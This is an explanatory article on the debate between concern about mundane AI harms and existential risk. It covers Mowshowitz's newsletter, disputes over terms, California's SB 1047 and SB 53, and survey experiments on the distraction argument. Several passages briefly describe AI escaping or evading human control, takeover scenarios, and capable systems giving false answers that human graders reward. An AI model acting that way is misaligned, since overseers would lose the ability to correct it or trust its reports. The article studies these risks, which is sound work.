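# Mundane harms and existential risk: a dividing line in the debate about AI

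## What does the line separate, and where did its vocabulary come from?

People who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence often divide them into two groups. The first is mundane harms, which are familiar in kind and limited in scale, such as a biased decision, a scam or a deepfake (a forged image, voice or video of a real person). A society can notice such harms and try to repair them. The second is the risks of catastrophe and human extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, draws this line more persistently than most and arranges each week's AI news roughly along it. He thinks the two worries mostly support each other rather than compete.

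On the about page of Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz says he begins with "mundane utility", his phrase for the ordinary practical usefulness of AI systems, then moves on to mundane harms and benefits, and then to new products and deals. He also covers catastrophic and existential risk. He hopes readers will stay for that part, but encourages them to read whatever they find most valuable. So the line is partly a convenience for readers, because those who only want to know what the latest model is good for can stop early.

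*AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the issue of November 5, 2026, is a fair example. It opened with useful applications of AI. Cisco, the network equipment company, planned to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years, and the leader of the pair had four weeks and unlimited use of AI to show that the plan could work. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had Anthropic's model Claude reduce 43 million comments, posted over 20 years, to a list of 6,454 top videos, which took about two hours. A companion section covered cases where AI had not been useful, mainly because people were not using it. The head of the shipping firm Flexport had asked a large European logistics company about AI, and the company said that German works councils made using it impossible.

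Mowshowitz then turned to the mundane harms. He declared the battle over deepfakes "entirely lost" and noted a copyright dispute over a copied game, a Chinese model that could compromise the Firefox browser, and the largest cryptocurrency theft so far, in which hackers took billions of dollars from the exchange Binance. Under "They Took Our Jobs", his regular heading for work that AI replaces, his example that week was interviewing job applicants.

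On the existential side of the line, Anthropic had warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning appeared in the document that a company files before it sells shares to the public, and Mowshowitz found it a very scary thing to put there. He gave two sections to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, and a third to the difficulty of aligning an intelligence smarter than humans, which means getting it to pursue the goals that people intend. None of this had hurt anyone, but it belongs with the existential risks because AI that improves itself could exceed people's ability to control it.

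Of these labels, only "mundane utility" appears as a heading in the issue. The rest of the sorting is based on the about page, and Mowshowitz follows his own order loosely, placing a section on OpenAI's fundraising between self-improvement and alignment. Some weeks the headings for existential risk are blunter. Three weeks later, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman under "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and some employees of AI laboratories under a companion heading for those who are not as worried.

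One item in the November 5 issue deliberately combines both sides of the line. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, joked that AI may kill everyone but can also find the best plastic box for a mini-fridge, so "it's impossible to say if its bad or not". The joke works because nobody would really weigh the two against each other.

### Definitions

A harm is "mundane", however large, if society can see it and try to put it right. The Binance hackers took billions, but the theft still counts as mundane because robbery is an old crime, the loss has a limit, and investigators know roughly what to do next. It is also a mundane harm when a bank's software wrongly turns down loan applicants from one part of town. Applicants can complain, journalists can count the refusals, and a court can order the bank to stop. Repair may come late or not at all, and the damage may last a lifetime for a family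 that never got its loan.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or damage on a very large scale, from which humanity could still recover. An example is a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI and that killed hundreds of millions of people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The obvious example is an AI that escapes human control and kills everyone. A less obvious one is a world where people live on, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can ever take the power back. Mowshowitz groups catastrophic and existential risk together and contrasts them with mundane harms, which works well enough for sorting the news. For other purposes the difference between the two is large, because the survivors of a catastrophe can learn from the mistake.

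None of these definitions mentions who or what is to blame. Misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, can therefore fall on either side of the line, depending on its scale. A swindler who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails does mundane harm, while a terrorist who has the same chatbot help design a pathogen creates a catastrophic risk.

Computer security has a similar spread. In early December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, filed some of the week's hacking news as its "low-key conventional part". He set aside for separate treatment the advances in cryptography that had just led the US government and eight large technology companies to urge a rapid change of encryption methods. Both stories are about breaking into things, but a break-in at one company is a different order of problem from a weakness in the codes that everybody relies on. (Some harms, such as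 many small ones that slowly add up, fit neither side well.)

Scale and permanence separate mundane harms from existential risk better than timing does. Many writers contrast near-term with long-term problems, but that wording has become less accurate. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the case for extinction risk on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the subject for over two decades. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. For anyone who agrees with them, extinction is a near-term problem too, and bias and fraud are not going to disappear soon.

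### Two communities and the letters of 2023

Two research and advocacy communities grew up around the two sides. AI ethics is concerned mainly with injustice and other harms from AI systems in use. Its members study privacy, intellectual property, the energy that AI models consume, the effect of bias on social justice, and the threat that misinformation poses to democracy. AI safety is concerned mainly with dangers from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, although in everyday speech the phrase can mean the safety of any AI product. The two communities have always overlapped, and some researchers belong to both. The wider public had little reason to notice the division before late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and its competitors hurried to catch up. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, a wave of calls to pause or shut down AI development followed, beginning with an open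 letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

The institute published its letter on March 22, 2023. The signatories asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the earliest writers on extinction by AI, thought six months was far too short and called for a complete halt. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that the signatories dwelt on hypothetical dangers while companies were already hurting people with existing systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, gathered signatures for a one-sentence statement, which Bensinger and colleagues quote in full. Its signatories wanted the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it does with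 pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field, all signed. Two groups of experts were now warning the public about AI, apparently about different things. Critics of the extinction warnings could answer them with the distraction argument, the claim that such talk draws attention and resources away from harms that AI causes now.

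### "Safety", "alignment" and "notkilleveryoneism"

By this time the people who feared extinction were having trouble with their own vocabulary. A 2021 doctoral thesis noted that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk, and that "AI alignment" had become more popular and was more specific. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, by the same writer, quotes a researcher who told the writer some years later, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". It adds that five years earlier the researcher might have said the opposite. Its solution is the term "AI x-safety", with the x standing for "existential".

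Yudkowsky similarly complained that "AI safety" had come to mean short-term, fundable topics that suited the academic left. At least one reader replied that he was describing a field already called AI ethics. "Alignment" had also broadened to include the daily work of making chatbots follow instructions and stopping them from explaining how to make drugs. Yudkowsky wanted a term whose meaning would be harder to broaden, so he campaigned to replace both with "AI notkilleveryoneism," a half-joking name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone.

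It is doubtful that anyone had taken the word "alignment" from researchers who were already using it. Paul Christiano is a longtime alignment researcher, and Morgan S (2026), in *Prosaic AI alignment*, counts one of his 2016 blog posts among the field's foundational texts. Christiano has pointed out that the word never meant only preventing AI from killing everyone. He first met it in the work of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who used "value alignment" to mean matching a machine's objectives to human values. MIRI defined an aligned system as one that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Christiano uses the word for the problem of building systems that try to do what their operators want. By that definition, teaching a model to follow instructions it already understands is alignment, while helping it understand instructions better only makes it more capable.

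All three definitions cover much more than survival. Christiano blamed the confusion on a community that was bad at defining its terms, and he had little sympathy for Yudkowsky's complaints about drift. But he rather liked the new name for the narrow problem of an AI that deliberately kills everyone.

Who first used the word "notkilleveryoneism" is unknown, and it may go back to 2022 or earlier. MIRI (2023) published a post on March 21, 2023, the day before the pause letter, about a neglected class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The inclusion of "alignment" in parentheses suggests that some readers still needed the older word. By May 10 the new word appeared without it in the title of a short blog post, *AI Notkilleveryoneism* (2023). The post welcomed the fact that the pause letter and Yudkowsky's response had suddenly made the danger acceptable to talk about. Perhaps, it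 added, people could now also admit how hard the problem was, and that society might have to hold the danger off through coordination for quite a long time before anyone found a technical solution.

The word never caught on widely. One critic of the movement, who chose to say "doomers", said this left outsiders without an accepted term, because they were told that "doomers" was rude and that "AI safety" now belonged to a different group with different politics.

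A stronger objection is that the name overstates the danger. Some researchers who take an AI takeover seriously doubt that it would kill literally everyone. The AI might care about people very slightly, much as most humans would choose not to exterminate an alien species, and a system that controlled a planet's resources could keep humanity alive with a tiny share of them. It might also spare people if other parties who cared about them could offer it something in return. One of these researchers thinks that a takeover probably would not lead to literal extinction, but also sees a substantial chance that at least a billion people die. For someone with those views, the name is misleading. It would be like describing work to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining more power as an effort to stop him from killing everybody in the United States, which is conceivable but not the main thing to fear.

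One answer is that naming a problem after an outcome does not mean predicting that outcome. Some people do mean the word more or less literally, though. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, write that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. But Yudkowsky has also allowed for stranger outcomes, such as an AI storing people and selling them to aliens a billion years later. Others think the name is too mild. *AI Notkilleveryoneism* admits that it still feels weird to talk about stakes "higher than merely killing all humans".

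The objection looks right about the word, but it does not change where the line falls. A takeover with survivors is still a permanent loss of control, so it is still an existential risk. The difference between extinction and such a takeover matters most to people who could accept rule by machines as long as humans survived and lived well. They need to know which outcome a warning is about, and this is rarely clear from the estimates people quote. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton twice. In one remark, he says he would tell governments that there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In the other, from April 2024, he puts the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50%. He gives no time limit for the second figure, and it is unclear whether he meant extinction.

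## Why keep the two kinds of harm apart?

People who believe, as Mowshowitz does, that the two worries mostly support each other may still have practical reasons to keep them apart. A law written for biased loan software may do nothing about a model that can help someone make a pathogen. A fix that works on today's chatbots may fail on far more capable systems. And if voters associate a word with prudish chatbots, it is a poor name for the effort to prevent extinction.

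### Different remedies

Governments can regulate AI in two main ways. Use-based regulation sets rules on what AI may be used for, such as hiring or medical decisions. Model-based regulation sets rules on how companies develop and release the most capable models, whatever anyone later does with them. In 2024 California nearly adopted a strong version of the model-based approach.

The final text of state senator Scott Wiener's bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely and a written safety protocol, with tests for whether the model could cause "critical harm". The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from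 2026 an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. These duties would have been the same whether customers used the model in a call center or a hospital.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, partly because it applied the same standards to very large models whatever they were used for. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the law should consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Under the bill, a very large model that answered customers' questions would have faced strict standards, while a small one that helped run a power grid would have faced none. He also feared that a law about only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for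 a catastrophe before acting, but pointed with approval to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Most of the risks he named, such as deepfakes, misinformation and threats to online privacy, were mundane.

Mowshowitz did not believe the message's point about false security, since Newsom had earlier worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on small developers and was now complaining that it spared them. He took the point about deployment more seriously but thought it was wrong. A sufficiently capable general model can quickly be put to any use, so the model that drafts a shop's emails may also be able to help with a cyberattack. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then anyone can run and alter the model. A rule about uses would have to restrain every hacker and hostile government that downloaded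 the file. If the model escaped human control, there would be no user to punish. Mowshowitz concluded that only the developers could prevent such outcomes without massive intrusions into everything else.

He also predicted that use-based rules would go badly for people who did not care about extinction. California would end up with "a long and ever growing list" of things that an AI must or must not do. The list would be vague, often absolute, and aimed at mundane harms, and he thought it would resemble the European Union's AI Act. Businesses trying to do something useful would bear the burden, while developers could build dangerous models without supervision. The policy analyst Dean Ball was even more worried, and noted that anyone seeking a state contract in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI.

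This prediction depended on California relying mainly on use-based rules, which it did not do. Newsom had asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help design new safeguards, and Mowshowitz read Li's involvement as a sign that rules on uses were coming. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group instead recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put those ideas into law, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 is also a model-based law, but the law firm Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version.

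Both bills had to define how bad a harm must be before the law treats it as more than an ordinary accident or crime. The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, which AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in effect since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | "Critical harm" | "Catastrophic risk" |
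| Human toll | "Mass casualties", with no number given | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident |
| Damage | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and crimes by AI | More than $1 billion in a single incident |
| Causes that count | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by an AI with limited human oversight; other harms of similar gravity | Expert-level help with the same weapons; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by an AI with no meaningful human oversight; an AI evading the control of its developer or user |
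| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations to train |
| Main duty | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish reports on new models and report serious incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53, which a California State Assembly committee analyzed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. The thresholds are also low. A bad train crash can seriously injure 51 people, so "catastrophic risk" in California law begins far below what Mowshowitz and others mean by the phrase. Neither bill has a separate category for extinction.

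In practice, SB 53's list of causes matters as much as its numerical thresholds in determining which harms count. The Binance theft cost billions of dollars, well above the law's financial threshold, but it would count only if a frontier model had carried it out with no meaningful human oversight or had evaded someone's control. Biased loan software does not count, no matter how many applicants it rejects. The single-incident rule also excludes accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up until society collapses.

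The threshold that decides which models SB 53 covers has quickly become outdated. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on December 4 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A writer on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, added that the company's figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Most of those Claude models are therefore not frontier models under the law, and Anthropic did not have to publish the required reports on them. Newsom's doubts about size as a measure of danger seem better founded now than in 2024, but they are a reason to measure models differently and give little support to regulating uses instead. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend any changes to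 the definitions by January 1, 2027.

Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois among the states with frontier AI laws, and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Congress may override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the proposal would override state laws related to AI development. That wording suggests that it would affect laws like SB 53 more than rules on hiring or medical decisions. Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November, may get to vote on the question.

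In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They hold that its benefits and risks arise mostly when people deploy it, and so reject the premise that the danger lies mainly in the model. One of their examples is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

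Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can usually learn from such failures. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience for catastrophic risks too, meaning a society that can absorb shocks and recover. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

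This argument is persuasive about hospitals and stock exchanges, which have regulators and good reasons to be careful, but less so about people who want to cause harm, such as terrorists, who would not wait for a tool to be validated before using it. It also depends on a forecast that people will stay in control of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their predictions are uncertain. If they are wrong about control, resilience may not be enough.

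"AI as Normal Technology" gives less reason to oppose SB 53 than one might expect. It proposes that governments make reducing uncertainty a leading goal of AI policy, and a law that makes companies disclose tests and accidents helps with that whether or not superintelligence is coming. The disagreement is sharper over measures that would stop a company from building or releasing a model.

### Fixes that may not carry over

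Society can usually correct a mundane harm such as biased loan software after the damage appears. Extinction allows no second attempt.

Ordinary incentives also do less to prevent existential harms than mundane ones. A person refused a loan has a reason to complain, and the bank has a reason to avoid a lawsuit. But the risk researcher Jason Matheny argued in 2007 that no individual benefits noticeably from paying to make human extinction slightly less likely, so markets will not supply enough of that protection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes his argument at the start of a survey of 29 research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI.

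Critch and Krueger distinguish safety from "existential safety", and ask when work on the first helps with the second. Self-driving cars, for example, can kill individual people. If engineers solve that problem with a method that also works on much more powerful systems, everyone gains. But Critch and Krueger worry that if the method works only on today's weaker systems, the good behavior of those systems may give researchers a false sense of security and cause trouble later. Newsom used the same phrase for a different worry, that the public might relax because the largest models were regulated.

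Methods that make today's chatbots honest might not work on more capable systems. If a chatbot gives a false answer about a train timetable, a person can look up the timetable and train the chatbot to do better. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications*, Christiano expects honesty to become harder to train, and more important, once systems are smart enough that people can no longer verify what they say. Human graders would then reward any answer that convinced them, true or false, so a system's scores might look excellent even while it gave false answers.

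For an irreversible harm, the evidence therefore has to come before release. When a reader asked Christiano how he would judge whether GPT-4 might kill everyone, he said he would first test whether the model could do so if it tried, and then consider whether its training might lead it to try. If both seemed plausible, he would make the developers explain why they were confident that it would not. He thought GPT-4 passed at the first step because it was not capable enough to kill everyone. Hardly anyone would demand this process for loan software, where it would be wasted effort.

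But Critch and Krueger also give a reason not to separate the two kinds of work too sharply. Problems of fairness, accountability and transparency in today's AI seldom threaten anyone's physical safety directly. If AI gains much more influence over the world, though, governing it ethically could become a matter of survival, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public now. Critch and Krueger think AI could conceivably cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. They also welcome the overlap between present and future problems because it gives researchers with different worries something to work on together.

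Christiano partly agrees. He says that existing systems are already misaligned in small ways, and that trying out alignment techniques on them keeps the research tied to evidence. Casper replied to Christiano's post in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*. He didn't dispute the post's main point, but objected to any suggestion that work on existential safety is unrelated to present applications.

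The argument about fixes is a better reason to distrust particular methods than to keep two separate fields. Critch and Krueger treat the question of which safety techniques will generalize as a research problem in its own right. One obvious worry is a method that relies on people spotting the machine's mistakes. A reliable way to shut a system down might help with both kinds of harm, if it still worked on a system that was trying to prevent the shutdown.

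### Shared names and bad reputations

In the post, Christiano worried mainly about public opinion. Companies were using alignment techniques to make their chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. He feared that people annoyed by those chatbots would come to think of the whole alignment problem as "making AI systems inoffensive" and turn against it. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10–20%, so he thought the confusion could do great harm.

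In his view, alignment lets developers decide whether a system will produce sexual content or discuss politics, and different developers can decide differently. As an alignment researcher, he did not take sides on those decisions. The only decision he wanted to influence was whether to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

One reader replied that the backlash had begun. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, had delayed version 2.0 to retrain it on pictures with the sexual material filtered out. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, apparently because the filter had also removed many harmless pictures of them. The reader knew of at least one person who had bought an expensive machine to train a less restricted model. Another reader complained that alignment now meant "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Christiano answered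 that even in the work on ChatGPT, honesty and helpfulness each mattered more than political correctness. These anecdotes from a comment thread can't establish how common the reaction was, but they illustrate how irritation with a mundane safeguard could lead people to build models with no safeguards.

A third reader doubted that a backlash would be so unreasonable. If customers could choose among many AIs that behaved differently, few would be angry. But if a handful of companies made all the AIs and gave them similar opinions, people would have good reason to fear the companies' power, and perhaps to distrust the techniques that gave them that control. Christiano replied that those people should oppose the harmful applications, or AI development itself, rather than hope that nobody learns to control AI.

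Mowshowitz sees similar damage in politics, where he complains that quarrels over AI ethics made "safety" a suspect word in Washington. In 2025 the Commerce Department did drop the word from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, whose work Newsom had cited in his veto. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the ethics quarrels may not be the reason, since the administration wanted faster AI development and had its own reasons to avoid the word.

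People who work on mundane harms also have a claim to the word "safety". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) objects that reserving it for extinction implies that bias and discrimination are not safety matters for the people they affect. Critch and Krueger come close to this usage when they remark that fairness problems are not often considered AI safety problems, because many of them pose no direct physical danger. But someone the police wrongly arrest because software misidentified a face might consider that a safety problem. A patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed because a hospital trusted bad software has a safety problem in the ordinary sense.

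The alternative labels also have faults. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI*, "near-term" makes people who study discrimination sound shortsighted, and "long-term" flatters those who worry about extinction. "Ethics" is a misleading name for one side, because some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI focus mainly on the far future. "Alignment" can also be a euphemism for harms that deserve a harsher word.

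The objection about "safety" seems right, and people who worry about extinction would lose little by accepting it. "Existential safety" describes their concern precisely and leaves the word "safety" for everyone else. The change may not help with the bad reputation, though, because a congressional aide who has learned to distrust "AI safety" would probably distrust "existential safety" too.

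## Does worry about extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, the month after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Nature published an influential version of the distraction argument in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that if countries picture AI as an all-powerful machine, they will compete to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argues that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion, so that other communities have little say.

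By 2025 the argument had become more about money and influence. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They accept that work on present harms and long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but they think longtermism prevents this in practice. They define longtermism as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now when multiplied by an almost endless number of future people. They point to the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed to alignment research. They also mention a fellow it placed with Senator Martin Heinrich before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

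Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, goes further and suspects that the AI industry uses extinction warnings as a strategy. Tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives instead point to a future catastrophe, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look small. His evidence is mostly about timing. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and seconds later praised voluntary rules that the industry had designed. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This is consistent with a successful industry strategy, but she may also have believed the warning and wanted to please business.

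Part of the disagreement is about whether the danger is real. The AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, agrees that if she is right, there is a strong case for spending the resources elsewhere. A participant in one online discussion imagined a police reformer who finds the newspapers full of worry that demons have possessed the police. The reformer would reasonably call this worry a distraction from corruption.

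But the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the species. Worried scientists give far higher probabilities. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are only personal judgments about something unprecedented. That is true, but Price's argument needs to count only the eight billion people alive now, not endless future generations. Price also gives no reason to neglect bias or fraud, and wants one community to work on both kinds of risk.

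### What the argument assumes

A danger can be real and still draw attention away from other problems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument from two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI (a) increases hype and investment, (b) lets technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves, (c) leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and (d) leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
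2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find these claims largely unsupported. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in policy debates because they already had money and power, and tobacco and energy executives usually played risks down. There is little evidence that companies steer discussion toward the future. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

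The second premise assumes that attention to one worry must come at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues see no reason why this should always be true, but they concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that ineffective.

Their reconstruction is a little unfair to the critics. The first premise requires all four effects, but any one of them could cause some distraction. Several of the rebuttals also depend on one or two anecdotes. They show that the critics have not proved their case, but not that the critics are wrong.

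Häggström, a mathematician who sympathizes mainly with AI safety, explains how growing interest in AI safety could either hurt or help AI ethics. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and money, AI ethics loses whatever AI safety gains. But a surge of interest in AI safety may convince people that the two fields together matter more than they had thought. The pool then grows, and AI ethics gains too if it receives enough of the increase.

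Suppose that newspapers print 100 articles a month about the dangers of AI, 50 on safety and 50 on ethics, and that an open letter then draws more coverage to safety. If the total stays at 100 and safety gets 70 articles, ethics falls to 30. But if the total rises to 150 and safety gets 90, ethics gets 60. Its share has dropped from 50% to 40%, yet it has ten more articles than before. People in AI ethics might feel that they were losing ground even while their coverage was growing.

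### Experiments on public opinion

The best evidence on individual opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and preregistered each one by recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

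Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

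The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some results will look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually count a result as significant if it is below 0.05.

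| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The result that best supports the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Perhaps a biased hiring tool seems less important to someone who has just read about extinction. But the fall may well have been due to chance, because it did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement about immediate harms instead of only one.

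In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and rated the two about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the public is much more concerned about immediate harms. Mowshowitz objects that the ratings show only that people consider extinction less likely, which is reasonable when the immediate harms are already happening.

Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the experiments measured opinions, not budgets or laws. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose between dangers that a survey respondent can rate equally high. Hoes put the finding modestly in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

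Other surveys are consistent with this. Friedrich, in *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals*, surveyed students for a 2023 course project and found that drawing their attention to AI safety increased their support for solving AI ethics problems. The website Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns about AI, including job losses and plagiarism, and found that people who worried more about one tended to worry more about the others.

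### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz called the Zurich result "rather definitive" and also fairly obvious. In his view, hearing about a new danger of something does not usually make its other dangers seem smaller and, if anything, makes them seem larger. He therefore thinks that worries about AI tend to strengthen each other, and that people should generally assume a claim of distraction is false.

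He admits some exceptions. Anyone with a fixed budget for reducing harm has to divide it. Some quick fixes for today's systems would not scale to more capable ones, so work on them does not reduce the risk of extinction. And in politics, when someone lists five dangers, opponents may attack the weakest one and ignore the other four.

But Mowshowitz also read more into the experiments than they support. He wrote that existential headlines seem to "clearly increase" concern about immediate harms, at least as much as headlines about those harms do. Six of the seven estimates in the table are positive, but only the one from Study 1 holds up after adjustment. That study measured capability with a question that also asked how likely AI was to cause the harm, and Hoes and Gilardi later worried that the question mixed different things together. The experiments are decent evidence that existential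 headlines do not consistently reduce concern about present harms, but weak evidence that they increase it.

Mowshowitz sees a much sharper conflict among the existential risks. People who mainly fear that a tyrant or a hostile country will control AI may want to spread the technology widely or build it first. People who mainly fear that nobody will be able to control it may want a few closely supervised developers, or none. A remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse, and he thinks remedies for mundane and existential harms seldom conflict in this way.

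### Laws, attention and money

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that covers the dispute, notes that the Zurich experiments on public opinion do not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulation. The fixed-budget exception matters most for these, because a summit has a limited number of sessions and a regulator has a limited staff.

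Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, looked for evidence of such effects in late 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which suggests that worry about extinction had not pushed out other concerns. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights since the extinction warnings. The UK's AI Safety Summit was a better example for the critics, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. The organizers said existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation.

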